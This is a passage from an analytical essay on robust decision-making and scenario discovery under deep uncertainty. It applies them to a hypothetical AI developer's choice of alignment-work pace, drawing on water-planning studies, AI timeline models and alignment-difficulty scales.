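Running more futures would not correct a badly chosen parameter range, because a larger sample only estimates the same figures more precisely. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding how small an ensemble can be before it ranks policies inaccurately. They measure accuracy against a baseline ranking, so a small ensemble can pass their test even if the baseline rests on a badly chosen range.

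The lower limit matters as well. If *T* runs from 12 to 20 years, the steady strategy's largest regret falls to just under 18, and minimax regret selects it. In general, minimax regret favours intensive work when the two ends of the range add up to less than 30 years, and steady work when they add up to more. The same rule applied to the planning team's two written scenarios, where the short timeline was 5 years and the choice switched to steady work when the long one passed 25.

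The case for ensembles assumes that analysts have less influence over the verdict when they choose ranges than when they choose individual futures. In this example, that is false under minimax regret, because the ends of the range have exactly the same effect as the two written scenarios. The assumption holds up better under average cost, at least for single futures. Adding one 35-year timeline to a set of two reversed the verdict, but adding it to ten thousand futures would barely change the average. To change the average much, an analyst would have to change the range.

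### What a longer range leaves alone

Extending the range of *T* to 40 does not change the boxes that describe the steady strategy's failures. The box *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 still has a density of 94.4 percent and a coverage of 68 percent, because the added futures are all successes outside the box. Cutting 5 percent at a time, PRIM would need about 14 extra cuts to remove the added years, and would then continue much as before.

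Changing the parameter range could therefore change a developer's decision about whether to adopt the steady strategy without changing where that strategy fails. This is somewhat reassuring for users of scenario discovery, who mostly want to know where a strategy fails. However, that finding is stable here only because the longer range neither added nor removed failures.

Suppose instead that staff are optimistic about alignment, so they cap *D* at 10 years and leave *T* at 0 to 20. The cap removes every future in which alignment takes longer, including three-quarters of the steady strategy's failures. The same box now has a density of 75 percent and a coverage of 36 percent.

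Raising the cap on *D* to 40 years makes the steady strategy fail in 75 percent of futures and the intensive one in 50 percent. The single condition *D* ≥ 20 describes the steady strategy's failures with 100 percent density and 67 percent coverage, so an analyst who prefers simple boxes would probably choose it. The developer would then read that hard alignment is the danger, with no mention of timelines, because the cap on *D* was set at twice the cap on *T*.

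### Spacing and correlation

Two analysts who agree on the limits of a range can still sample it differently. So far the sampling has given each year of *T* the same number of futures. But a planner might care as much about the difference between one year and two as about the difference between 10 and 20. Sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same number of futures. A logarithmic scale cannot start at zero, so *T* here runs from 1 to 20.

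The steady strategy fails in 47.5 percent of futures when timelines are spaced evenly over that range. Logarithmic spacing raises this to about 68 percent, because half the timelines are then shorter than four and a half years. It also raises the intensive strategy's failure rate from about 21 to 47 percent. Steady work has the lower average cost under even spacing, at 14.25 units against 16.9, but intensive work is slightly lower under logarithmic spacing, at 20.4 units against 20.5. The largest regret stays the same because the ends of the range have not moved.

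One sample is spread evenly over years and the other over doublings, so an analyst who says she has treated all timelines alike also has to say which unit she used.

Correlation is easier to overlook, because most sampling software varies each parameter independently by default. The developer may think that long timelines and hard alignment go together, for instance because both would follow if AI turned out to be harder than expected. Suppose it keeps only the futures in which *D* and *T*, each from 0 to 20, differ by at most five years. The steady strategy still fails in 50 percent of them, but the intensive strategy's failure rate drops from 25 to about 7 percent, because alignment can then take more than twice the timeline only if the timeline is under five years.

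A colleague might believe the opposite, that a sudden breakthrough would bring AI early and leave it hard to understand. To represent this, the developer could keep only the futures in which *D* and *T* add up to between 15 and 25 years. The intensive strategy then fails in about 31 percent of those futures.

| Futures sampled | Steady fails | Intensive fails | Lower largest regret | Lower average cost |
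|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* and *D* independent, 0–20 | 50% | 25% | Intensive | Steady |
| *T* extended to 0–40 | 25% | 12.5% | Steady | Steady |
| *T* from 1 to 20, logarithmic | 68% | 47% | Intensive | Intensive, barely |
| *T* and *D* within 5 years of each other | 50% | 7% | Intensive | Intensive |
| *T* + *D* between 15 and 25 | 50% | 31% | Intensive | Steady |

The intensive strategy has the lower failure rate in every row, as it would under any sampling, but on each of the other two scores, the better strategy changes at least once.

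A box also fits the failures badly when *D* and *T* are correlated. If the two stay within five years of each other, the failures form a thin diagonal strip, and the box *T* ≤ 12, *D* ≥ 8 falls to 80 percent density and 37 percent coverage. Logarithmic spacing barely affects this box, which then has 97 percent density and 71 percent coverage.

### Tests of which conditions matter

Analysts who sample widely and evenly often call their approach scenario-neutral. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying idea that if the futures are spread evenly over a wide enough range, the way an analyst generates them should not affect how robust a strategy looks. Researchers in water planning have tested this idea.

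Julianne Quinn and colleagues tested this for the Upper Colorado River in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020). Hundreds of farms, towns and other users hold water rights there, and those with older rights generally take their water first. The team built four sets of futures. One sampled river conditions evenly around the recent historical record, another followed climate projections, and a third followed reconstructions of the river's flow in earlier centuries. The fourth sampled evenly over a range wide enough to span the other three.

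For each set, the team identified the conditions that contributed most to each user's shortages and ranked the users by robustness. Both the conditions and the rankings differed between the sets. According to a summary in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages and the choice of factors to monitor could vary starkly. An agency that chose its warning signs using the historical set might track the wrong ones if the future turned out closer to the climate projections.

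This result is less reassuring than the running example, where a longer range for *T* added only easy futures and left the boxes unchanged. Quinn's team changed ranges and correlations together, so the new sets could contain dangers that the old ones lacked. For the same reason, their four sets cannot show how much of the difference came from the ranges alone. An earlier conference abstract on the basin, *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* (2019), lists five sets, two of which differ only in their ranges. It concludes that designing scenarios for such a problem is "itself deeply uncertain". The 2020 paper also ranks water users rather than policies, so its rankings do not show that a planner would have chosen a different policy.

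Hadjimichael, Quinn and Reed (2021), in *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages*, studied correlation in one part of the basin using two sets of futures, both with a drier climate. In one set, farmers respond to the drought by irrigating more. In the other, some farmers lease their water rights to other users, so demand for irrigation falls. The two sets therefore have opposite correlations between dryness and irrigation demand, like the last two rows of the table, and both are plausible. The choice between them changed which users looked robust and which factors seemed to matter.

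The same problem affects DICE, a well-known model of climate and the economy. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) compared 19 sets of assumptions about DICE's inputs, and only the three least important inputs kept the same rank under all of them. Analysts could therefore identify inputs to ignore more reliably than inputs to worry about.

### Tests of which strategy wins

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, asked whether the choice of futures changes the ranking of strategies as well as their scores. They used the Lake Problem, a hypothetical case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for 100 years. More pollution brings economic benefits, but past a certain point the lake deteriorates sharply. The model has five uncertain inputs, such as how quickly the lake clears pollution naturally.

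The team generated 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures each, using three patterns. Uniform sets covered the whole space evenly. Targeted sets ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. Diverse sets clustered around four contrasting points, as climate studies often build many variations on a few emissions pathways. The team tested 4,611 pollution policies on every set and scored them in 11 ways, including minimax regret, average performance and the share of futures with acceptable results.

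Changing the pattern generally changed the scores by more than 10 percent but hardly changed the rankings. McPhail and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of policies and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau was close to 1 in most comparisons. The exceptions mostly involved unusual scores, such as one that measures how lopsided a policy's results are. The number of futures in a set barely affected the rankings.

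A planner could therefore have used almost any of the sets to pick a policy for this lake, but not to promise a level of safety. This supports the case for ensembles, because it suggests that once the limits are fixed, the analyst's choice of sampling pattern has little effect on the decision. But the clustered sets, which resemble an analyst's choice of four contrasting futures, also produced nearly the same rankings. If hand-picking would have led to the same policy, the planner gained little from the ensemble.

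Every set in the test had the same limits on the five inputs, so the test can't show the effect of changing those limits. Rankings of 4,611 policies can also agree closely overall even if the top policy changes, and only the top matters to someone choosing one policy. McPhail and colleagues warn that their results are likely to be specific to this case. They also found that scores changed least for economic benefits, which vary smoothly with the inputs, and more for the two pollution measures, which have sudden thresholds. The running example also has a sudden threshold, since the steady strategy's cost jumps from 0 to 30 units where *D* equals *T*.

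Changing the parameter ranges can change which plan performs best. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport planning experiment by Kwakkel and others (2012). A fixed plan beat one that adapts to changing demand when the futures covered a narrow range of passenger demand, but lost to it when the range was wide. This makes sense because flexibility adds cost and helps only if conditions vary. An analyst who sets the range of demand therefore largely decides whether flexibility will look worthwhile.

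Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, varied both the limits and the shape of the sampling distributions for a reservoir in Ethiopia. They drew climate conditions from a uniform distribution, a normal distribution, and an extended version of each, and sampled two economic quantities in much the same way. They then scored the alternatives on how much of farmers' water demand they met and on net present value, the sum of future costs and benefits in today's money.

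The extended distributions gave lower robustness scores, whereas a longer range in the running example made both strategies look safer. This is presumably because the extra futures in Ethiopia were on balance harsher, while the extra timelines were all easy. An analyst can't assume that a wider range is cautious without knowing which kind of future it adds. Reis and Shortridge also ran scenario discovery on the most robust reservoir and found that the choice of distribution could change which vulnerabilities were identified.

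Ciullo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about real choices. They studied flooding along the lower Po River in northern Italy, where nobody knows exactly how high the water must rise before a levee gives way. In 2014 a levee on a tributary failed in a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it. They simulated 4,500 floods, sampling the failure level of each stretch of levee evenly from its top to two metres below. They compared three options: doing nothing, raising the levees at critical points, or strengthening them.

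The team then asked how the options would rank under 15 other assumptions about the levees, each a bell curve centred between 0.6 and 1.3 metres below the top. It did not rerun the model. It gave each existing run a new weight:

weight = probability density of the run's conditions under the new assumption ÷ density under the original sampling

If the new assumption makes a run's conditions three times as likely, that run counts three times. The best options for the five areas that flooded are listed below, with the percentage chance, under even sampling, that each keeps damage below a set limit.

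| Area | Best under even sampling | Best under the 15 other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthen (100%) | Strengthen in all 15 |
| 2 | Strengthen (81%) | Raise in all 15 |
| 3 | Raise (79%) | Raise in all 15 |
| 4 | Raise (76%) | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if they are stronger |
| 5 | Do nothing (74%) | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if they are stronger |

In areas 4 and 5, the best two options were only two percentage points apart under even sampling, so their change in order is not very surprising. The result in area 2 is more worrying. Strengthening led by six points there under even sampling, which had seemed to assume the least, but it did not come first under any of the 15 more specific alternatives. However, all 15 centre on the middle of the range. The team chose them for simplicity and advises others to get such assumptions from experts.

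*Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a reservoir study of the Rufiji basin in Tanzania, found a similar result at the design stage. Computer searches for robust designs produced designs that differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used.

The tests suggest that scores change easily with parameter ranges and sampling choices, and that rankings are more stable but can't be assumed to hold. A direct comparison of the two kinds of power would require giving one team written scenarios and another team ranges for the same decision, and none of the tests does this.

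### Deliberately wide ranges

Reis and Shortridge recommend sampling uniformly from extended ranges, and RAND's 2003 book gave similar advice about including implausible futures. This is good advice for scenario discovery because a wide range is less likely to miss a danger. If the developer has cut *D* off at 10 years, no algorithm can find the failures beyond that. Including extra easy futures does little harm.

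Extending the range of *T* does some harm because the added futures use up runs. If *T* extends to 100 years, the steady strategy fails in only 10 percent of futures and the intensive one in 5 percent. A thousand runs would then contain about 100 of the steady strategy's failures instead of 500, so PRIM would have fewer failures to analyze.

Using a wide range affects which strategy looks best. Minimax regret favours steady work at any upper limit above 30 years, so making the range as wide as possible decides the question in favour of saving money. In the airport case, a wide range favoured the adaptive plan. Quinn and colleagues included a deliberately wide set among their four, but it did not resolve the disagreement among the other three.

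### Several rival sets of ranges

A second reply is to stop looking for one correct set of ranges. Eos reports that Quinn and colleagues recommend considering numerous competing hypotheses. Patrick Reed, a co-author, writes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems, and that analysts should therefore also vary the designs of their experiments.

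The developer could run three sets, with *T* up to 10, 20 and 40 years. Intensive work does best on all three scores in the first set, on failures and largest regret in the second, and only on failures in the third. The case for intensive work therefore weakens as the range extends to longer timelines, which a single set would not show.

Rival sets take more work to run and explain, and many analysts do not use them. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025), for example, samples its uncertain prices and demands evenly and independently between one lower and one upper bound. Energy modellers know of this weakness, and *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), a review of methods for dealing with uncertainty, lists the need for subjective parameter bounds among the criticisms.

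Combining the rival sets reintroduces the analyst's judgment. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the draft review of its new Colorado River rules, explains where the 400 river-flow sequences came from. The agency took 36 from the record since 1988, 64 from climate models, and 100 from a set that combines a drying trend with greater variability. It added 50 based on a severe sixteenth-century drought and 150 that blend older climate projections with reconstructed wet and dry spells. An algorithm chose the sequences in these last two groups to differ as much as possible from the existing sequences and from one another.

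Before choosing the 150, the agency discarded 996 of the 5,600 candidates as too wet, so that dubious high flows would not shift the whole set. It did not apply this filter to the 64 sequences from newer climate models, which supply most of the wettest single years in the final set. Both decisions may be sound hydrology, but the agency's scores are percentages of futures, so a source with more sequences has more influence on them. The agency also kept only 50 of the 100 drought sequences, to save computing time. Had it kept them all, goals that fail in droughts would probably have scored a little lower.

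The agency avoids part of this problem by also showing the drying set separately in every vulnerability analysis, so readers can see what happens if the current decline continues. Separate results for all five sources would show whether any alternative's rank depends on the mixture.

### The point at which the choice flips

Analysts can also report how far a range has to move before the recommendation changes. The developer can do this for the upper limit of *T*, with *T* starting at 0 and *D* still running from 0 to 20:

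| Score | Upper limits that favour intensive | Upper limits that favour steady |
|---|---|---|
| Share of futures failed | All | None |
| Average cost | Below about 17 years | Above about 17 years |
| Largest regret | Below 30 years | Above 30 years |

With this table, people no longer have to agree on the limit. If one official would stop at 20 years and another at 28, they would choose the same strategy under any one of these scores. If the second would go to 40, they would choose differently under largest regret and would know exactly what they needed to argue about. The table also makes a limit of 20 look less neutral, because it lies between the two thresholds, the only range where largest regret and average cost favor different strategies.

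Babich Morrow (2025) makes the general case for this kind of test in *From climate risk to action*. Analysts of climate adaptation usually study how uncertain inputs affect the estimate of risk. She argues that they should also study how those inputs affect the decision, and should call a decision robust only if the same option stays best over a range of inputs. By that standard, the switch at 30 years matters more than the halving of the steady strategy's failure rate.

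The weights that Ciullo and colleagues used make it possible to find thresholds for beliefs, as well as for limits, with little computation. Suppose an official puts the chance of a timeline under ten years at 75 percent. Half the futures in the original ensemble have such timelines, so each of those runs gets a weight of 1.5 and each of the others gets 0.5. Both strategies then cost 18.75 units on average, so 75 percent is the break-even point. The developer found the same point earlier, but finding it with weights takes no new runs.

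Weighting can only adjust the importance of futures that were run, so if *T* is limited to 20 years, no weighting can represent the view of an official who expects 35. This is a better reason for the developer to sample widely than the hope of being neutral. The developer can run one wide ensemble and let each official narrow it by weighting, as long as enough runs remain. If the ensemble extends to 40 years, an official who considers only timelines under two years would be relying on a twentieth of the runs.

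Thresholds also have a weakness, because each one depends on everything the analyst held fixed. If failure costs 60 units instead of 30, the threshold for average cost moves from about 17 years to about 24, and the threshold for largest regret moves from 30 to 60. A developer that announced "steady work is better only if you count timelines over 30 years" would hide the fact that the 30-year figure depends on the cost it assigned to failure. It could publish thresholds for several failure costs, but with nine or 17 parameters it would have to choose which few to show.

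A flip can also be trivial. When the upper limit is just above the 17-year threshold, the two strategies have almost the same average cost, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. At an upper limit of 40 years, their average costs differ by more than 16 units. The developer should therefore report the cost difference on each side of a threshold as well as the threshold's position.

Ciullo and colleagues suggest that when a belief changes the ranking, planners should investigate how reliable that belief is. On the Po, the ranking in two areas depends on how weak the levees are, which engineers can check by surveying them. The developer has no comparable way to check a 30-year timeline.

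## AI timelines and alignment difficulty as model parameters

A developer that wants limits for the timeline, *T*, has to take them from forecasts, and there are hardly any forecasts of alignment difficulty, *D*. Researchers have done a good deal of work on timelines, much less on alignment difficulty, and very little on models that include both.

### A range for the timeline

Modellers must choose a milestone before they can give a timeline a range. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the near-complete automation of AI research and development. Sarma and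 colleagues report forecasts for three broader milestones.

| Milestone | Whose forecast | Central estimate | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Mid-2028 | 2 |
| AI does over 99 percent of AI research and development | METR's model, February 2026 | 2032 | 6 |
| AGI, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines it | The site's users, early 2026 | About 2033 | 7 |
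| Machines outperform humans at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 21 |
| Full automation of labour | The same researchers | 2116 | 90 |

METR's milestone is the closest to *T*, because coding is only part of AI research and automating all labour also depends on how quickly employers adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it affects society. A safety team needs the first date, because a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it.

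The estimates in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart, even though machines that outperformed humans at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a single definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

The developer must also decide whose forecasts to use. Kwa thinks any reasonable timelines model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. By the thresholds found earlier, intensive work wins on all three scores if the range ends in 2036. If the range extends to the survey's 2047, steady work wins on average cost, and if it extends to 2116, steady work also wins on largest regret.

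Forecasts also change while people are planning around them. The Metaculus estimate was about 2070 in 2020 and moved 37 years earlier over the next six years. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. A planner who set a narrow range around any one of these figures would soon have had to revise it.

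There is some evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks, including a set of mathematics problems called MATH. Sarma and colleagues recount that AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress, with the true results falling in the far upper tail of their predicted distributions. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. These were forecasts of test scores a year or two ahead, so they are only indirect evidence about dates decades away.

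Older evidence suggests the opposite error. Forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, so the early ones expected it too soon. This finding comes from a small dataset, but together with Steinhardt's it is a reason to widen a timeline range at both ends.

An average of expert opinion is a poor substitute for a range. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81 percent and another quarter said 30 percent, so a midpoint would reflect the views of few of them.

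The newest forecasts are least useful for setting the upper limit, which had a large effect on the developer's choice. In its latest update, the AI Futures Project says that its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group admits that it had not made this clear earlier and that its authors had not all made the same assumption. Kwa sets aside the possibilities that progress stalls or is deliberately slowed. Sarma and colleagues mention a long stagnation in AI as a real possibility but do not develop it. A developer that copied its range from these sources would leave out many of the long timelines that favour steady work, without having decided that they were implausible.

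Some of the forecasters think an Automated Coder could be many years away even if progress is as fast as feasible. For Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, the AI Futures Project's model produced a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent, leaving a 20 percent chance of a later date.

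The developer could deal with the missing futures by splitting *T* into the time the technology needs and any delay that governments or companies impose. Forecasts would inform the first part. The second would need a separate argument, more about politics than computing, which people could dispute on its own. If the developer can influence the delay, for instance by supporting regulation, the delay belongs among the policy levers rather than the uncertainties.

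### Why alignment difficulty has no unit

The running example measures *D* in years of safety work at the ordinary pace, so the figure depends on how many people do the work, how good they are and how much AI helps them. Two researchers who agree about the technical problem could give different values of *D* because one assumes today's safety teams and the other assumes teams ten times as large. People also disagree about what would count as finishing. A forecast that research will be automated in 2032 can eventually be roughly checked, but there is no agreed test for whether alignment took eight years or 12.

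Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described three broad cases for alignment difficulty in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) rather than giving a number. In the optimistic case, existing techniques were largely sufficient, and the main dangers were misuse and familiar faults on a larger scale. In the intermediate case, catastrophe was plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic case, alignment was essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

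The pessimistic case shows why *D* has no natural upper limit. If the problem has no solution, *D* is infinite and falls outside any range the developer can enter into a sampling program. The developer could add such futures separately. Suppose that alignment is impossible in a fifth of the ensemble, and that in the rest *T* and *D* are spread evenly from 0 to 20 as before. The steady strategy then fails in 60 percent of futures and the intensive one in 40 percent. Their average costs rise to 18 and 22 units, so the steady strategy's cost advantage grows from 2.5 units to 4.

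In the example, the more hopeless alignment is, the less the developer should spend on it, because money spent on an unsolvable problem buys nothing. But the example has no strategy of ceasing to build such systems, which was Anthropic's answer to the pessimistic case. The three cases differ in what people ought to do as well as in how much work they face, and an analyst who turns them into low, medium and high values of one parameter would lose the first difference.

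Sammy Martin proposed a finer scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), a post on LessWrong. The levels run from alignment by default, in which AI systems turn out safe without special effort, to alignment being effectively impossible. They differ in the kind of technique that would be enough to align AI systems. People with different views can use the scale as a common vocabulary, and research managers can use it to see which methods would be wasted at each level.

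The scale ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distances between them. Level 8 is harder than level 4, but not necessarily twice as hard. A model needs distances, so the analyst has to invent them. Suppose the developer leaves out level 10, samples the other nine equally often and keeps *T* between 0 and 20 years. It could assume that each level adds two years of work, from two years at level 1 to 18 at level 9. Or it could assume that level 1 takes one year and each later level takes twice as long as the one before, so that level 9 takes 256 years.

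| Years of work at each level | Steady fails | Intensive fails | Failures that intensive work prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more than the level before | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Twice the level before | 62% | 51% | 11 points |

The developer has sampled the same nine levels in both rows, but intensive work prevents less than half as many failures in the second. No evidence supports either conversion. The developer could instead keep the levels as categories and report results for each one. That would be more honest, but the developer would still have to decide what doubling the pace of work achieves at each level, and at the harder levels more of the same work may achieve nothing.

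Later measures have not filled the gap. Sarma and colleagues list indicators for officials to watch in five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing, and capabilities that matter to national security. None of these indicators measures how hard alignment is. The Centre for Future Generations uses a yes-or-no question about scalable alignment, which avoids making up distances between levels of difficulty but cannot show how much more work would be needed if the answer is no.

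*T* and *D* may not be independent either. Halstead thinks that poor alignment and poor reasoning about evidence could become the bottleneck for automated coding, since a company can't hand over its software to systems it can't rely on. Progress in coding would then slow until alignment improved. In that case hard alignment would tend to go with long timelines. The intensive strategy failed least often under this pattern in the earlier tests. The slowdown would provide some of the extra time that harder alignment problems need, though this is only one forecaster's conjecture.

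### What current timeline models calculate

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025, since revised) is the best-known public model of AI timelines. It starts with projections of computing power and human research labour, the two inputs that produce better software. It then combines computing power and software quality into a single quantity called effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. Once coding is fully automated, a milestone called the Automated Coder, a second phase models research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and continues to superintelligence.

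Forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version of the model relied on time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would take. The AI Futures Project now says this method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. It has added two alternatives, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

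The group prefers uplift and explains it with a model of only three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the same update, Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The update also cites an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 that gave an average of 4, and a corrected reading of such surveys that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

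| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

The answers range from nine months to nearly four years. Most of the variation comes from the present uplift, which could in principle be measured today. The final value matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 (the median in the full model) adds only about four months. An analyst with time to investigate only one input should therefore choose the present uplift.

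Asking engineers how much AI speeds up their work is a doubtful way to measure it. In a randomised METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. A later METR study found uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The tools have improved a great deal since the first trial, so its estimate of speed is out of date, but engineers may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

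The AI Futures Project runs all three methods and combines the results using weights that each author chooses. The three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs came straight from data. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project expected growth to slow and entered a rate between fivefold and sevenfold a year. The uncorrected surveys of Anthropic staff implied that uplift was doubling about every two months, but Kokotajlo entered five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues.

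These adjustments are defensible, and both lengthen the timeline. They are also the kind of choice that could pull three methods towards an answer the group already expected. The group raises this possibility itself and says its members tried not to look at results while they set the inputs. The one exception it reports is that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift values. Few modellers publish such details, which outsiders need to judge whether anyone shaped the model to fit an expected answer.

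### A smaller model and an economic one

Kwa built METR's alternative because he found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to time horizons. By his count it has 33 parameters, while his has eight. Two equations do most of the work:

growth of software efficiency = [*L* ÷ (1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*vx*))

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. In the second equation, *x* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of effective compute to the level at which AI automates half of the tasks. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so they get through those tasks twice as fast when *f* is 50 percent and a hundred times as fast when it is 99 percent. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. A higher β means each further improvement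 in software is harder to find.

The parameter *v* sets how quickly growing capability turns into automation, and a small range of values for it can produce very different timelines. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, a spread of less than threefold. To go from 50 to 99 percent automation, effective compute must grow by a factor of 99 raised to the power 1/*v*, which is about 1,000 at the low end of the range and about 240 million at the high end. At the growth rates of January 2026, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, this would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 at the high end. The full model gives different dates, because automation speeds up the research and the growth in computing power later slows, but the gap between them is wide for the same reason.

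Kwa describes his ranges as "basically educated guesses" from other models and from asking around, and says that the exercise took about 15 hours. He samples most quantities independently, with values near the middle of each range more likely than those at the ends. In his sensitivity analysis, *v* and β affect the date most. He left out research taste, so the model does not cover what happens after AI automates research. He also deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates the last fraction of the work.

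Unlike either of these models, GATE, which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, includes the wider economy. It combines models of AI development, the tasks AI can automate, and economic growth. Investment pays for more computing power, which allows more automation, which raises output and so the money available to invest. This feedback could matter for long timelines, which depend on whether anyone can keep paying for larger systems. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth responds.

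The developer could not test its strategies with any of the three. In XLRM terms, they supply plenty of uncertainties and many of the relationships, but their results are dates, automation rates and economic output. They don't include whether alignment was finished, so no safety strategy can fail in them. The AI Futures Model comes closest to having a policy lever, since its latest version simulates the training of the leading AI system and can estimate how much a cut in computing power would slow progress. An official could use it to estimate how much time a restriction would gain, but not whether that time would be enough to finish alignment.

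### When the growth curve does the work

The AI Futures Project's models show how a single assumption can determine a forecast. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated time horizons, and its forecast depended heavily on a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the curve had little support in the data and determined much of the result regardless of the other inputs.

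The mathematics bears this out. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The total time for *n* doublings is then:

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

This never exceeds 60 months, however large *n* becomes, so the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, whatever its starting value. Under ordinary exponential growth, the time horizon would always remain finite.

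| Growth needed | Doublings | Exponential | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| About a millionfold | 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 60 months |

If an analyst overestimated today's time horizon by a factor of a thousand, the forecast date would be off by 60 months under exponential growth but by only 14 under the superexponential curve. An ensemble that varied the starting horizon but kept the superexponential curve would therefore produce a tight cluster of dates, which a reader could easily mistake for a well-supported forecast.

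In his reply, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and the team amended the model, but he still considered superexponential growth plausible. One argument for it is that if AI systems eventually do every task that people can do, however long, their time horizon will have no upper limit, and steady exponential growth would never reach that point. The replacement model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. The old model's forecast for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder was December 2028, but Lifland had set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he did not know about.

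The replacement made the shape of the curve a parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project now agrees that people disagree strongly about the parameter and that their predictions differ greatly as a result, which was one of its reasons for turning to uplift. Forecasts by other groups have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues report that an influential 2020 model comparing AI with the computing power of the human brain put AGI at around 2050, that later analyses with updated inputs moved the date to about 2030, and that modest changes to the model's biological estimates could shift it by decades.

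### Sampling one model and running several

Making the curve a parameter was an improvement because an ensemble can now include both kinds of growth. Some other structural choices can also become parameters, such as the ceiling on the automation curve. The AI Futures Model sets this ceiling at 105 percent, so AI does all coding once the curve has covered about 95 percent of the distance to it. The model treats a permanent human advantage at some coding tasks as unrealistic. Kwa finds 105 somewhat arbitrary and uses a ceiling of 100 percent, which the curve approaches but never reaches. A modeller could sample the ceiling, and a small change from 100 percent to just above it would determine whether full automation ever happens.

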